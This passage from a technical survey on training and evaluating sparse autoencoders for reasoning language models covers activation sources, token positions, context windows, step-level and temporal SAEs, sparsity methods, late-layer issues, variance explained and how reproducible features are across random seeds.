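The most direct choice is to sample fresh traces from the model under study. Venhoff and colleagues did this for each of their nine reasoning models, and Zhang and colleagues for their distilled 1.5B model. Fresh traces contain the states the model reaches when it reasons, including when it makes mistakes, as long as the researcher doesn't keep only the traces with correct answers. But rare behaviours contribute few activations. Comparing two models is also harder, because each wrote different text, so a difference between their features may only reflect the wording.

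Using another model's traces avoids generating new ones. OpenThoughts-114K, for example, is a public collection of R1's traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Galichin and colleagues used it for their distilled Llama model, which writes similarly to R1. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used the same collection for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which don't normally write such long traces.

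A model run on another model's reasoning trace may process text it would be very unlikely to write. Suppose that after a line of algebra it gives "So" a probability of 90% and "Wait" 1%, but the trace continues with "Wait". The activations that follow come from a recheck that this model almost never starts. An SAE may find a clear feature in those activations that has little to do with how the model reasons. This is a particular concern for the ORZ models, which don't write like R1.

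General text can contain too few examples of states that are common in reasoning. EleutherAI's *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* contains SAEs for a distilled reasoning model, but the SAEs were trained on educational web pages. Suppose a state occurs once in 2,000 tokens of reasoning but once in 10 million tokens of web text. A billion tokens of web text would contain 100 examples, while half a billion tokens of traces would contain 250,000. With only 100 examples, a dictionary entry for that state would barely reduce the SAE's training loss.

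Galichin and colleagues took half of their billion tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from R1's traces. The chat half helps to show whether a feature is specific to reasoning, since a feature for doubt might be just as active in a hesitant email. Goodfire instead trained two SAEs for R1, one on its own general reasoning dataset and one on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. A feature that appears in both SAEs is less likely to depend on the subject, but finding one requires matching features between two separate dictionaries.

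OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* allows a more direct test of how the training text affects the SAEs. It offers SAEs for the distilled Llama-8B model, with versions trained on 800 million tokens of general text, 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, or 400 million of each. Neuronpedia lists a later-layer SAE from the mixed version, at layer 23 of 32 with 32,768 features, as *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*.

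Whatever text is used, the activations should come from the exact model under study, especially near the output, where SAEs trained on the base model are least reliable. *Llama Scope* (2024) tested SAEs trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B on its instruction-tuned version, using 4,000 chats. They worked without significant loss at every layer except the last.

For a study of an RL-trained model, fresh traces are the best main source, with a smaller share of general text for contrast.

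### Which positions to keep

Different features are active in a reasoning model's prompt, trace and final answer. Goodfire saw a strong shift between the three in R1, and found that the model's stock opening phrase behaved more like part of the prompt.

Sampling positions at random gives the prompt, trace and answer very unequal weight. With a prompt of 150 tokens, a trace of 10,000 and an answer of 350, the trace supplies 95% of the activations and the prompt 1.4%. The token that gives the final answer is only one of the 10,500 positions, but it is where Bangera and Gupta could best detect the effect of reinforcement learning in their small model. It helps to label every activation with its trace, position and part, and to decide how many activations to draw from each part.

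Another option is to train a separate SAE for each kind of text, but this makes the SAEs harder to compare. Cheng and colleagues trained one on 108 million tokens with a chain of thought and another on 65 million tokens without. They also used different batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. A feature that appears in only one of the two SAEs might therefore reflect these differences in training rather than the reasoning.

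Some positions also have far larger activations than others. An attention sink is a token, such as the first one in the text, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reviews evidence that extreme activation values occur on the same tokens as attention sinks and become more pronounced in larger models.

A few such positions can dominate SAE training because it penalises squared error. Suppose 999 activations have a norm (length) of 50 and one has a norm of 3,000. The squared norms total about 2.5 million for the 999 and 9 million for the one. That single position makes up 78% of the combined total, so training strongly favours features that reconstruct it.

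Rescaling all activations by the same factor doesn't fix this imbalance, because their relative sizes stay the same. *Llama Scope* multiplies every activation at a layer by one number to bring the average norm to $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the target is 64. If the average norm was 16, the factor is 4, and an activation with norm 1,600 becomes 6,400, still 100 times the average. The rescaling does make it easier to reuse training settings across layers.

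Rescaling each activation separately to the same norm removes the imbalance, but it also discards the activation's overall size, which might carry information. The alternative is masking, which leaves out of training any position whose norm is, say, more than ten times the median for that layer. Masking only the first token isn't enough, since Goodfire found sinks near the end of R1's opening phrase. The SAE's features at masked positions are then unreliable, so the analysis should skip those positions too.

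A researcher can quickly check whether a few positions with very large activations dominate the data by computing the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. If this direction changes sharply when the largest activations are left out, those positions dominate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates the component from 50,000 middle-layer activations in each of eight models, none of which was trained by RL to reason.

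### What a 1,024-token window misses

Galichin et al. and Cheng et al. both used text windows of 1,024 tokens. But the distilled Llama model that Galichin et al. studied wrote an average of 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 12,400 on AIME 2024.

Keeping only the first 1,024 tokens of a 10,000-token trace discards about 90% of it. The SAE then trains on the model restating the problem and making its first attempt, but probably not on late changes of approach, and never on the final answer.

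Cutting the trace into ten consecutive windows keeps every token but removes most of the context. The token at position 5,000 becomes token 904 of its window, so it can attend to only 903 earlier tokens instead of 4,999. If the model is rechecking a result from position 1,500 at that point, the result is outside the window. Only about 10% of the pairs of tokens in the trace fall within the same window. The first token of each window can also become an attention sink, which can add nine sinks in the middle of the reasoning.

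*Llama Scope* gives some evidence that SAEs trained on short sequences perform only modestly worse on longer text. It trained SAEs at layer 15 of the 32-layer base model on 1,024-token sequences, then applied them to 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. But these were ordinary documents rather than reasoning traces, and the average error could stay low even if an SAE missed a rare feature that matters late in a trace.

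The SAE processes one position at a time, so the window limits only the text that goes through the language model. A better method is to run the whole trace through the model and keep the activations from 1,000 random positions. This takes more computation than a short window but no more storage, and every activation has its full context.

### Steps and sentences instead of tokens

A token-level SAE can show exactly which tokens activate a feature. But a reasoning step may contain 40 tokens, each with its own active features, and many of those features depend on how the step is worded. Some researchers therefore use one activation for each step or sentence.

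Zhang and colleagues collected activations for their method, RISE, using 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They had the distilled 1.5B model generate a response to each problem and split the responses into steps at a delimiter symbol. They then ran each question and response through the model again and kept the residual stream only at the delimiters. Attention lets the delimiter's position draw on the whole step, so a single vector can summarise it. The dictionary has 2,048 features, only a third more than the activation's 1,536 dimensions, because Zhang and colleagues expected reasoning behaviours to be much simpler than language as a whole.

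The information in the delimiter's activation depends on the layer. At the last layer, which Zhang and colleagues used, the delimiter's output directly affects only the first token of the next step. A reflection feature found there might encode reflection in the step that just ended or a prediction that the next step starts with "Wait". Comparing the feature's activations with the labels of the steps before and after the delimiter would help distinguish these possibilities.

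Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence instead. Their models answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test covering many subjects, which gave 430,122 sentences. They trained SAEs with between 5 and 50 features and allowed at most 3 to be active per sentence. A language model then named the type of sentence behind each feature after reading 200 examples, and other language models scored the names on three questions:

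- Can a reader with only the name and description tell which sentences belong?
- How well does each sentence fit its category?
- Do the categories describe different kinds of reasoning?

Across the nine models, the combined score levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. A person also labelled 15 categories from the RL-trained ORZ-7B without seeing the labels a language model had given them. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one didn't. The person tended to name the subject matter, such as "Calculate physical properties", while the language model named a reasoning function, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Some categories may therefore be topics as much as types of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories lean towards mathematics.

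The categories also looked stable. In SAEs trained with five random seeds at layer 16 of 28 in ORZ-7B, 93% of features matched a feature in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The usual rate for large SAEs is about 30%. However, Venhoff and colleagues also report that the decoder directions within their SAEs were often nearly parallel, with cosines close to 1. If that is true of these SAEs, even unrelated features could pass the threshold, and the high match rate would be weaker evidence of stability.

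Averaging also hides when a direction was active. If a direction has strength 10 at the word "Wait" and zero at the other 19 tokens of a sentence, its average is 0.5, the same as if it had strength 0.5 at every token. Averaging would therefore make a brief signal that a step has gone wrong hard to find.

### Building the sequence into the method

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE to reconstruct the text of a reasoning step instead of an activation. The encoder starts as a copy of a small language model, either Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. It takes in the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and converts its final activation into a sparse vector. The decoder, another copy of the model, reconstructs the current step from the earlier text and this vector.

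Because the decoder already has the context, the vector only needs to carry new information. For example, if a step copies the number 48 from an earlier line, the vector only needs to indicate which number to use. A penalty on the sum of the feature strengths discourages extra information, and an automatic controller adjusts the penalty to keep that sum near 10.

Yang and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from these features or those of token-level SAEs. They used either the features at the step's last token or a combination of those from all its tokens. "Fits context" means that the step follows from what came before, whether or not it is correct. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain, so lower is better.

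| Property | Problems | Simple baseline | Token SAE, last token | Token SAE, all tokens | Step SAE, Qwen | Step SAE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | GSM8K | 70.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct (accuracy) | MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Fits context (accuracy) | MATH-500 | 55.1% | 60.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length (error in tokens) | GSM8K | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
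| First token (perplexity) | GSM8K | 61.0 | 103.5 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The largest gains are in length and first token, but these are the least surprising. The decoder can't reproduce a step without knowing how it starts and where it ends, so training forces this information into the vector, whereas a token-level SAE doesn't have to encode it. The gains in correctness are smaller, and on MATH-500 the token-level SAE did slightly better.

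Yang and colleagues suggest that models contain some information about whether a step is correct before they write it, but the experiment doesn't show this because the encoder has already processed the whole step. Their comparison also shows that information can be present even when a prediction fails. For the Qwen version, predicting length from the encoder's activation before the sparse layer gave an error of 22.7 tokens, against 2.1 from the sparse features. The sparse features are computed from that activation, so it already contained all their information in a form that was harder to extract.

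A swap test gives better evidence that the features leave out the background. Yang and colleagues took the features of one step and decoded them after a different context. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was from the original context, with average ratings between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. Still, the method mainly describes the content of a step. Neither starting model was trained by RL to reason, and training can change the encoder, so its features may not match any the original model uses.

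A temporal SAE stays closer to the usual design. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the idea that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level features, which must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own. The other 80% help with whatever remains. An additional loss then encourages the high-level features to be similar at neighbouring tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ stands for the high-level features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of this loss for one text in a batch of $N$ is

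$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

If there are two texts, and a token's features have a similarity of 0.9 to those of its neighbour and 0.1 to those from the other text, the loss is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.1, or both are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. The loss is therefore lower for features that last within a text and distinguish it from other texts.

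Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160m (layer 8 of 12) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12 of 26), neither of which is a reasoning model. Classifiers using the temporal SAE's features were much better at identifying the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, than classifiers using features from ordinary SAEs. They were equally good or only slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. When the text switched from Newton's *Principia* to a genetics question and then to the Bhagavad Gita, the temporal SAE's high-level features changed at the boundaries, while an ordinary SAE's features changed almost from token to token.

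This could help find states that last through a long calculation. But the loss favours the topic of a problem over events in the reasoning. A three-token sign of a mistake makes neighbouring tokens less similar, and a state of doubt that occurs in every trace makes different traces look alike. The low-level features can still represent both, so a search for rechecking should include those features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* applied a temporal SAE to layer 16 of an RL-trained model to follow features across training.

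Because the method needs neighbouring tokens, a researcher who keeps 1,000 positions from a long trace should save them as 500 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent positions.

### Storage and speed

Galichin and colleagues' setup shows how large the data can become. One billion activations with 4,096 dimensions, at 2 bytes per number, take up

$$10^9\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 8.2\times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

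or about 8.2 terabytes for a single layer. Nine layers would need 74 terabytes. A first sweep can be much smaller: 20 million tokens from a model with 1,536 dimensions take 61 gigabytes per layer, or about 550 gigabytes for nine. Sentence averages are smaller still. At ORZ-7B's 3,584 dimensions, 430,122 of them fit in 3.1 gigabytes.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire prepared the traces in advance, then ran them through the model at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines would need about six hours for the whole job. At 100 tokens per second, it would take nearly a year. These figures don't include writing the traces, which is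 slower because the model produces one token at a time.

A researcher can also avoid storing the activations. *Llama Scope* used a buffer that it refilled and shuffled at regular intervals, which mixes activations from different texts so that a training batch doesn't consist of nearly identical activations from neighbouring tokens. The researcher can delete activations after use, but then has to run the text through the language model again for every new SAE. If they plan to try many SAE settings on the same layer, storing the activations may be cheaper. The text is worth keeping either way, since a billion tokens at 4 bytes each take only 4 gigabytes.

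## Training the autoencoder and checking its quality

An SAE should reconstruct each activation accurately while using few features. These aims conflict because using more features nearly always reduces the error, so training has to limit the number used. The usual methods do this in different ways, and the choice of method affects how strong the features look and whether a second training run finds them again.

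### Keeping the number of active features low

The simplest method adds a penalty to the squared error. In the version that Galichin and colleagues used, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, so it adds up the strengths instead of their squares. $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

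The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength $a$ and a direction of length 1. The loss is then $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=5$, the value Galichin's team used, a true strength of 10 comes out as 7.5, and anything below 2.5 comes out as zero. Shrinkage could therefore hide a state that the model spreads over many directions. For example, ten perpendicular directions at strength 2 add up to a vector of length 6.3, but the penalty would remove all ten unless the SAE learns one direction for the combination.

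TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values:

$$f=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Cheng and colleagues explain that this avoids shrinkage because nothing in the loss pushes down the strengths that are kept. But every position gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or an error in a calculation. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so $k$ is an average and some positions can use more features than others.

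JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts. If $h_i$ is the value before the threshold, then

$$f_i=\begin{cases}h_i & \text{if } h_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. That number changes in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so in practice researchers use a smooth approximation near the threshold. The table shows what each rule does with the same five values.

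| Feature | Value before the rule | ReLU | TopK, $k=2$ | JumpReLU threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

All of these methods can produce dead features, which are dictionary entries that never become active. An inactive feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't change it, and it stays dead. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a large set of SAEs from the team behind the Qwen models, used an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 to prevent this. This kind of loss usually trains the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, so that they get updated too. Almost all of the released SAEs had a negligible number of dead features.

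A feature can also look dead because the researcher hasn't checked enough text. If it activates once in 500,000 tokens of reasoning, a count over 100,000 tokens will probably miss it.

### Two recipes

The SAEs that Galichin's and Cheng's teams trained on distilled models are examples of how to combine the settings. The second column describes the SAE that Cheng's team trained on text with a chain of thought.

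| Setting | Galichin and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 of 32 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 13 of 28 |
| Dictionary | 65,536 features, 4,096 dimensions | 65,536 features, 3,584 dimensions |
| Sparsity | L1, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of steps | TopK, $k$ falls from 200 to 20 over half of the first pass |
| Data | 1 billion tokens | 108 million tokens, four passes |
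| Batch | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to zero over the last 20% | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight updates | About 244,000 | About 422,000 |
| Active features per position | 85 on average | 20 |

Both recipes start with weak sparsity and tighten it during training. This gives features time to become useful before the autoencoder is restricted to a few active features at a time, which should leave fewer of them dead.

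The Llama SAE has about 537 million parameters. The encoder and the decoder each have 65,536 × 4,096 weights, or about 268 million, and the offsets add about 70,000. In 32-bit precision, the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight take up about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the SAE and four to work out the updates:

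$$6\times(5.37\times10^{8})\times10^{9}\approx3.2\times10^{18}$$

A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish training the SAE in about four and a half hours. Running a billion tokens through the first 19 of 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model takes about $9.5\times10^{18}$ operations, three times as many as training the SAE. Running them through layer 30 takes $1.5\times10^{19}$, so a sweep over several late layers should collect the activations from all of them in a single run.

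The finished SAE explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Variance is based on squared distance, so the unexplained 15.8% means that the typical error vector is about 40% as long (√0.158 ≈ 0.4) as an activation's typical distance from the average. That is a large error, and it could include weak signals that matter for the reasoning.

### Starting from an SAE that already exists

A researcher may not need to train an SAE from scratch, because the number of available SAEs has grown quickly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several of the larger collections and adds new SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

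| Collection | Models | Training of the models | Text used for the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1, one layer | RL-trained, with supervised stages | Reasoning in general, or mathematics |
| Llama-Scope-R1-Distill | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | General text, mathematics, or both |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | Six base models, one instruct model | Qwen's own pretraining data |
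| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Instruction-tuned | Educational web pages |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | General models | Google's own data |

Goodfire first uploaded an incorrect version of one of its R1 SAEs and replaced it on 17 April, so anyone who downloaded the SAEs before then may have the wrong version.

*Qwen-Scope* is the most useful collection for studying depth, since it includes the final layers. Its one instruct model, Qwen3.5-27B, has SAEs for all 64 layers. The other SAEs are for base models, so they can serve as a starting point for an RL-trained model made from the same base.

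Fine-tuning an existing SAE makes sense if it already works reasonably well on the new model. A researcher can test this by running it on a few hundred thousand positions from fresh traces and comparing its error with that on the original model. *Llama Scope*'s base-model SAEs transferred well to the instruction-tuned model at every layer except the last. This suggests fine-tuning the SAEs for most layers and training a new one for the last. A short fine-tuning run may be enough. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built new SAEs for GPT-2 from features of earlier ones, and brief tuning brought the variance explained close to the usual level.

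Fine-tuning also keeps the numbering of the features, so one can see which ones changed. But it can make the old and new models look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a similar problem with the original Gemma Scope. Google used the same random seed for every SAE in it, so features at neighbouring layers may appear to match partly because the SAEs shared a starting point. A fine-tuned SAE alone is therefore not enough evidence that reinforcement learning left a feature unchanged.

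### What changes near the output

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth because every layer adds to it. If all activations become $c$ times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of $c^2$ but the L1 penalty only by a factor of $c$, so the same $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda/c$. A $\lambda$ that gives 85 active features at layer 19 could give several hundred at layer 30. Rescaling the activations to a standard average norm fixes this, and so does choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer to reach the same L0.

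A harder problem is that late activations contain a lot of information about the next token. The Qwen vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, more than twice the number of features in a dictionary of 65,536. If the SAE can reduce its error by giving each common next token its own feature, it may have too few left for rarer states, such as doubt about an earlier result. When a late-layer SAE has many features for tokens like "the" and "=" but none for doubt, it is worth trying a larger dictionary before concluding that the model has no such state.

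Squared error in the residual stream also doesn't account for how strongly the unembedding amplifies each direction. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives an example in which the unembedding multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error in the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error in the scores as an equal error in the second. Training an SAE on the residual stream penalizes both errors equally, while an SAE trained on the scores would be fitted almost entirely to the amplified direction.

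Whether removing the scaling helps depends on the features and on the measure used. Xiao and Wilson trained on synthetic data with known features and measured how well the learned directions matched the true ones. Removing the scaling before training improved the match from 0.50 to 0.84 when the true features were sparse in the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they were sparse in the scaled space. In three language models, removing the scaling gave a better reconstruction of the internal state in all 18 settings, while keeping it gave better scores in 17 of them. Someone studying how the model picks its next word might therefore prefer to keep the scaling, while someone looking for a state behind that choice might prefer to remove it.

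Another option is to train features directly on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced an early form of this. In November 2026, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, extended the idea to a chain of layers. Their method starts at the end of the model. An encoder turns the residual stream entering the last layer into sparse features, and a decoder turns those into a prediction of what leaves that layer. The loss compares the resulting token probabilities with the original ones:

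$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability based on the sparse features. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same for every token. If the original probabilities are 60% for "Wait" and 40% for "So", and the probabilities based on the features are 50% each, the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

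A preliminary round trains each layer with 64 active features to give it a reasonable start. The method then works backwards from the last layer to the first, freezing each layer's features and training the layer before to predict them, while reducing the number of active features to 32. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

Across eight models, replacing one layer at a time caused an average divergence of 0.048 nats, slightly less than the 0.052 for the end-to-end method from 2024. The most active features also affected the output more (removing them changed it by 0.216 nats, against 0.185). But the models were small, none was an RL-trained reasoning model, and the generated texts were at most 50 tokens long.

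Features trained to predict the next token will describe the next token, which limits what they can show about reasoning. If one of them is active before "Wait", that is weak evidence that the model has noticed a mistake, because training would have produced such a feature whether or not the model notices mistakes. The method seems better suited to tracing where the choice of "Wait" comes from, since it links the last layer's features to earlier ones.

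SAEs trained very late in a model can also be useful in practice even when we don't know what each feature means. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, trained SAEs at layer 27 of two 28-layer Qwen models and used the features to choose and order problems for reinforcement learning. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% with ordinary GRPO, and reached a set target in 42% fewer steps. So the late features contained useful information about the problems, though they may have reflected topic or format as much as reasoning.

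### Variance explained

The standard measure of reconstruction is

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average.

A few positions with extremely large activations can make the fraction of variance explained almost meaningless. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. About 99.9% of that variance lay along the first principal component, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly, but they missed 33% of the variance in the remaining directions. When the first component is reconstructed this well and holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the error in the remaining directions is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the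 reported error, or about 890 times in this case.

The 84.2% score for the distilled Llama model is probably not inflated in this way. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the first token included, one easy direction held 97% of the variance. If the same were true here, an SAE that learned only that direction would score about 97%. A score of 84.2% may therefore be a better result than 99.96%.

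The remedy is to subtract the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by about a third. Users of an SAE that someone else has trained can at least report the error outside the first component. For Gemma Scope 2, this error was typically about twice the overall error. For *Qwen-Scope*, it was about 99 times the overall error, but the gap almost disappeared when the 0.8% or so of positions with extreme norms were left out. The Qwen team had removed such positions from training, so users should remove them too.

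The problem may be smaller at a model's final layer. In Pythia-1.4B, a general model, the first component accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the final layer. Checking whether the same is true of RL-trained models would be easy and take very little compute.

### What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Variance explained weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the model's output more than others. A more direct test is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the text. The usual measure is the increase in cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 60% to 54% after the replacement, the loss at that position rises from 0.51 to 0.62.

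The average loss can hide damage at the positions that matter most. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens contains 20 places where the model starts to recheck its work, and the replacement raises the loss there by 2 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to about a seventh. If the loss is unchanged elsewhere, the average rises by 0.004. It is therefore better to report the loss separately for the first words of rechecks, for calculated numbers and for the final answer.

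The test also runs on fixed text, so after each prediction the model gets the correct next token, even if it would have chosen a different one. When the model generates its own text, one different token can change everything that follows. If a replacement changes the chosen token at 1% of positions, the chance that 500 tokens all come out the same is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%.

KL divergences likewise add up over a text. For a trace $y$ of $T$ tokens,

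$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,Q(y)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Kaneko and colleagues found an average of 0.048 nats per token for single layers of their small models. At that rate, a trace of 3,900 tokens would accumulate about 187 nats, and the model with the reconstruction in place would almost never write the original trace. It could still reach the right answer, since many traces can solve the same problem, but this means that a small loss on fixed text is a poor guide to how the reconstruction affects a long chain of thought.

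The effect of an error also depends on the layer. An error at layer 20 of 28 can spread through attention and distort the reasoning even when every word stays the same, which an error in the last layer's output cannot do.

The natural test is to let the model solve problems with the reconstruction in place at every position, then compare its accuracy and trace length with those of the original model. If accuracy falls sharply, the SAE has missed something the model needs. Experiments on a single feature can avoid most of this damage by adding the feature's direction to the original activation, as Galichin and colleagues did, instead of replacing the activation with a reconstruction. This preserves the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct.

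### Whether a second run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, so different random seeds can produce different dictionaries. To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared. For SAEs with 32,768 features on a small Pythia model, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other.

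Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the layers between them. Many of the unshared features still had good explanations, so a good explanation isn't evidence that a feature would appear again in another training run.

Venhoff and colleagues found a match rate of 93.3% for the RL-trained ORZ-7B at layer 16 of 28. This figure isn't directly comparable, because their SAE had only 15 features and used activations averaged over each sentence. The SAE's decoder directions were also nearly parallel, which may have made matches easy to get. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.85 with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.72, which would count as a match. Subtracting the average decoder direction before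 matching would show how much of the agreement comes from this shared direction.

The instability may mostly affect features that researchers care less about. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region into features differently each time.

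The most important features aren't always stable across seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much the loss rose when it removed each one. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 47 of the top 50 features typically failed to reappear under another seed. These were mostly features that jointly reconstruct the first principal component, and different runs use different combinations of features to do this. They make up only about 1% of the dictionary, which may be why a random sample of unstable features, like the one in the study of 96 SAEs, looks harmless.

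The training objective had a large effect on how many of the top 50 features reappeared. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 6% reappeared with TopK and 97% with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Adding a mild L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in accuracy or sparsity. Thus the penalty that causes shrinkage also makes the most important features more reproducible. If a TopK SAE is already trained, its user can leave out every feature whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more. Doing so brought the share to between 77.5% and 96% in the affected models.

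This is a reason to recheck findings from TopK SAEs on Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues selected the features with the highest total activation in a distilled Qwen model, and the top feature had nearly the same strength on easy, medium and hard problems. This is consistent with a stable reasoning process, as they suggest, but also with a feature that helps reconstruct the first component. Comparing the feature's decoder direction with that component would help distinguish the two explanations.

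### How far to trust the benchmarks

Researchers often use SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to choose between SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of these tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training, and training SAEs on artificial data with known features.

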